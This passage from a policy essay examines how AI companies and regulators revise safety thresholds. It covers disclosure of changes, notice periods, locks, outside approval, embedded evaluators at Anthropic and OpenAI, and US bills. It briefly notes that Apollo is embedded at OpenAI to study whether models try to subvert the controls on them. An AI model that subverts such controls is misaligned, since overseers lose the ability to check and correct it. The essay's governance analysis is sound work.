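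But nobody made the imagined commitments. A critic writing them today knows what models can do and can choose a threshold that models have already crossed, just as a company can choose one that models have not reached. Other people would guess differently about 2020, and no record could settle the argument. The condition for ending the pause is also vague, because safety researchers may never agree.

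A narrower version would use only thresholds that companies have published. Anthropic, for example, could no longer clear its current models with its old test, which was based on software tasks of two to eight hours. Failing to clear them would not prove that they are dangerous, since the test may have been a poor one, but the company would have to explain why it no longer finds the result worrying. The old text serves as evidence of what the company believed before it had much to lose by acting on the answer. Treating that text as permanently binding would go too far, because it would preserve mistakes and discourage companies from publishing specific thresholds.

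### How much the cases can show

Three enlargement cases and four AI cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they are not a random sample. They are well known because someone moved a condition or delayed a reward. A company that kept an inconvenient threshold would attract less attention, so revisions may be less common than they seem.

AI developers also influence one another. They read each other's frameworks, compete for the same customers and respond to the same governments. If four leading companies loosen their pledges, their decisions are therefore not four independent tests of why companies do so.

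There is little data on whether rival developers and officials believe a given company will stop at its threshold, because nobody regularly asks them how likely they think it is. Researchers therefore infer belief from conduct, but conduct has other causes. Rivals may race ahead because they distrust a pledge, or because they want to win regardless of what others have promised.

The enlargement findings are also disputed. *Ukraine and the EU Enlargement* argues that the design of conditionality has always been flawed and that the EU lost interest in the Western Balkans once the region was at peace. If the EU's need for security drove enlargement, credible conditions may have mattered less than the leading model implies. For AI, that would shift attention from the wording of thresholds to whether governments and companies want restraint enough to accept its drawbacks.

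## How to revise a threshold and still be believed

A company or government that wants to change a threshold without losing trust can limit its own freedom to change it. It can publish more about each change, wait before the change takes effect, follow rules it wrote earlier, or let someone else decide. No AI developer or regulator described here does all four, so much of the evidence comes from revisions that damaged trust because they lacked such limits.

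### Showing what changed

The easiest step is to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. An entry for Anthropic's May 2025 revision might have read "security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders: weaker". Zhu proposes requiring such a list by law. The EU's code calls for an explanation of how and why a framework changed, and California calls for a justification, so a company can satisfy both with a line saying that it made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive, without telling readers which ones it loosened.

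The main argument for a duty is that developers now leave out nearly two-thirds of material changes on the strict count. Zhu also found that developers whose accounts contained more separate items left out a smaller share (a rank correlation of −0.58), while the length of the account mattered less (−0.24). Both correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight revisions. More items will not help much if each one is vague. Microsoft and OpenAI listed items in the same ratio to material changes (six for 21 and twelve for 42), but Microsoft failed to identify 86 percent of its changes and OpenAI 57 percent.

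A list can also fail because the company that writes it decides which changes are material, and can describe a change that is partly stronger and partly weaker as an improvement. A redline guards against omissions because software can mark every edit, but the one that Zhu checked in full did not show whether two of the five material changes made the commitments stronger or weaker. A redline is also of little use when a company rewrites the whole document, because almost every line is marked. And if a company moves a promise to another document, the redline will show only a deletion. The list and the redline work best together, because readers can use the list to find the important edits and the redline to check that the list is complete.

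### Notice, and a lock near the threshold

With a notice period, a company publishes a change some time before it takes effect and follows the old text until then. Staff, regulators and rivals can object while the company can still reconsider. AI companies currently give little notice. Anthropic can publish a new policy on the day it starts, and California law and the EU's code both allow a company to explain a change afterwards. A notice period should apply only to changes that loosen a commitment, since nobody gains from making a company wait to become more careful.

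A notice period for changing a threshold fails unless it is longer than the company's foresight. If managers know in March that a model will probably cross the threshold in September, a 90-day notice period only requires them to announce the change by June. Long notice also has a drawback, as the EU's delay of its high-risk rules showed. Companies that expected the delay had a reason to stop preparing months before it became law.

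A stricter option is a lock, which stops a company from loosening a threshold for a model already close to it. A lock would have kept Anthropic from applying its narrower security standard to the models it was about to release in May 2025. None of the developers discussed here has adopted a lock, so there is no direct evidence that locks work.

It is hard to decide when a model is close to a threshold. According to Brinsa, when one set of Anthropic's figures implied that its research had sped up by a factor of 1.97, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A company with a lock would have a reason to prefer "less than two", or to test later. A leading developer is also always close to some threshold, so a broad lock might stop it from ever correcting a mistake.

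Both problems are smaller if the lock depends on a date instead of a test result. The looser text would apply only to models whose training starts after the notice period ends, and computing records can show when a training run began. A company might still present further training of an old model as the training of a new model, so the rule would have to define what counts as the start of training.

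### Update rules and outside approval

Whoever sets a threshold can also say in advance what would justify changing it and how they will work out the new one. The proposal to keep the EU's compute threshold at a tenth of the largest known training runs is one such rule. For a capability test, the rule might require replacing the test once most harmless models can pass it.

An update rule needs something that stays fixed. Stelling and colleagues want developers to state the most risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity, partly so that any later weakening would be visible. A company could then change its tests freely as long as the resulting risk stayed below that limit. But update rules cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw, and a company can drop the rule itself, as Naver did with its sixfold trigger for testing.

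Outside approval is the strongest device because the party that benefits from a looser threshold no longer decides on it. The approving body needs the full evidence and the power to refuse, and the company must not be able to dismiss it. The body's own power also needs limits. Greece and Bulgaria were each able to hold up North Macedonia's EU accession over a separate dispute because each of the EU's 27 members has a veto. A small body that decides by majority on published criteria would be harder for one member to block.

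### Protecting those who complied

Changing a threshold can penalise the people who took it seriously. If the setter tightens the threshold, it can give those who met the old one a fixed period to meet the new one. If it loosens the threshold, it can't refund what people who complied early spent, but it can count their completed tests towards later duties.

The EU's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market is a poor model for protecting companies that prepared for an old standard, because it rewards launching early whether or not a company prepared. An exemption for companies that had met the old standard would reward preparation. This exemption should expire, and it should end immediately if new evidence shows that a system is dangerous. Otherwise, the public will bear the risk of protecting companies' earlier work.

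Staged rewards reduce the temptation to rewrite a threshold. The EU's payments to Montenegro for individual reforms are one example. An AI developer could earn the right to use a model internally, then to offer it to a few vetted customers, then to release it generally, with safeguards required at each stage. In the earlier example, a company rewrote its rule because that would lose it 10, while halting would lose it 20. If missing a safeguard delayed only the next stage, at a loss of 5, the company would lose less by complying than by rewriting the rule.

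In AI, though, the first stage may be the most valuable, because a company that uses a model to speed up its own research gains much of the benefit before any customer sees it. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). That puts a condition on the first stage, but the delay is short and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

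### A worn-out test, replaced

Suppose a company must apply strict safeguards to any model that would give a novice a better than one-in-ten chance of making a biological weapon. It tests for this with a biology quiz. Under its framework, the company must propose a new test if more than half of the models that laboratory trials later clear had passed the quiz. The quiz stays in force until an outside body approves a replacement.

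Nine of the last ten cleared models passed the quiz, so it is no longer a useful test. The company proposes a practical test in which novices carry out harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help. It keeps the one-in-ten threshold and presents the change as a technical update.

Assume, as in the earlier example, that one new model in five has the dangerous ability, and that such a model passes the quiz 99 percent of the time. Under the company's proposed pass mark, 90 percent of dangerous models and 15 percent of harmless ones would pass the practical test. A lower pass mark would raise those rates to 98 and 30 percent.

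| Test | Models given strict safeguards, per 1,000 | Dangerous models missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old quiz | 918 | 2 |
| Practical test, company's pass mark | 300 | 20 |
| Practical test, lower pass mark | 436 | 4 |

The company's version would spare hundreds of harmless models from safeguards they don't need, but it would miss ten times as many dangerous ones. The change therefore belongs on the list as a weakening, even though the threshold has stayed the same.

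| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company publishes the results that show the quiz has worn out. |
| 30 | It publishes the proposed text, a redline, a list of changes with their directions, and the expected error rates. The outside body receives the full test, which is too hazardous to publish. |
| 90 | The body rejects the company's pass mark, approves the lower one and publishes its reasons. |
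| 180 | The new test takes effect for models whose training starts on or after this day. |

The company began training another model before day 0 and will finish on day 120. The quiz still applies to this model. It will almost certainly pass and need strict safeguards, although there is a roughly even chance that the new test would not have required them. Six months after release, the company can ask the outside body to reassess the model with the new test. The company could also have postponed the training run until day 180, which would have delayed the model but done no harm.

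Older models that failed the quiz stay cleared. They took it when few harmless models could pass, so a model that failed had only about a 0.3 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with about 0.7 percent for a model that fails the new test. Retesting the older models would add work but little safety, unless new evidence about one of them appeared.

The weak point is that the error rates are hard to measure. If 30 percent of harmless models pass a test, there is about a 15 percent chance that at most one of ten harmless reference models will pass it, so a company could honestly report a much lower error rate than the true one. The miss rate is even harder to measure, because there are few models that everyone agrees are dangerous. The outside body would have to rely on judgment, so its independence would matter more than the arithmetic.

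### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest equivalent to such a body in 2026 is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside an AI company. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access and said that METR would publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The two had already worked together on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

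*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. The company can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). For its November study of AI research at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check the conclusion.

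A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted study. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a reply of 4 December, because the material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee. Byrne's argument is stronger, since a parliamentary committee does not build AI models, though every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. A body that approves changes to thresholds would need the same access.

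OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the deal. That right had proved useful by early December, when Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During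 AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged employee-level access. Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI may still expand the pilot, but so far it has loosened a commitment within about nine weeks without saying so.

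Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it can't be, because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before the arrangement began. METR has since published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including that Anthropic's August report had understated how close the company was to a threshold. That counts against the claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. The point about authority still holds, because METR can report a bad revision but can't stop it.

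### Amodei's principles and the bills before Congress

In his November essay, Amodei sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the industry's overall pace. As Stanton reports, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. The government could block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The speed limit might be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors.

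Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and he says compliance should not shield a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under such a law, a company could still rewrite its own framework, but the new text would not entitle it to release a model. How much control the company lost would depend on who defined unacceptable risk.

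In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution. A leading company could still benefit from rules that keep its competitors behind it, so legislators have a reason to write the thresholds themselves.

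*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
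| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Would it take revision out of the company's hands? | Mostly not | Yes, for the decision to release | Yes, for standards on release and internal use |

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would keep most of their control over thresholds, but the government could block a model as a backstop. Under the MONITOR Act, a company that loosened its framework would still need approval for its next release. This requirement would not necessarily restrain a model the company used only internally, and much of the risk from automated research comes from internal use.

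The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow. But "specify" could let a company propose its own limit, so the company would lose control of that limit only if CAISI also had to approve it and any changes. Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies could keep rewriting their own thresholds until the middle of 2028, subject to emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary.

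Federal action may come sooner through audits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor checks whether a company followed its rules, so the company can still revise a rule before the audit unless the auditor must approve changes.

### Slow approval, vague drafts and political regulators

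Outside approval can be slow, and models improve quickly. In the worked example, the change took six months, during which the company applied safeguards to a model that may not have needed them. If only loosening needs approval, delay does not make the public less safe, but it gives an advantage to rivals outside the system. A deadline for the approving body would help, provided the old rule stayed in force if the body missed it. Some changes are hard to classify as tightening or loosening. Zhu coded 54 of 306 traced changes as stronger in one respect and weaker in another. A company would have to split such changes so that the stronger part could start at once.

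Strict rules on revision may also make developers' first frameworks vaguer, as California's penalties for breaking a framework might. Stelling and colleagues found that even without such rules, most developers already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing. Legislative proposals can be vague too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal law described how to override state laws in far more detail than how to define or measure thresholds.

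One remedy is to reject any threshold that does not name a test, a result and a consequence. Another is to let companies mark a threshold as provisional, with an expiry date. The lock and the notice period would apply only to firm thresholds, so companies could experiment openly and outsiders would know which promises to rely on. If a company marked every threshold as provisional, outsiders would at least know that it had not firmly committed to any of them.

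The objection about regulators is the hardest to answer, because governments move thresholds for political reasons too. The United States blocked Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed it again within months in return for a share of the revenue. In July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach to releases, under which the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days.

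The same devices can restrain a regulator, which can publish its criteria, list its changes, give notice and defend its reasons in court. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, which would also suit a company that fears being blocked. This is harder with emergency powers, because a government needs to act quickly against a dangerous model and may not be able to reveal how it knows the model is dangerous. Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures only after 18 months. In the meantime, a developer might be ordered to halt without any federal standard that would have let it predict the order.
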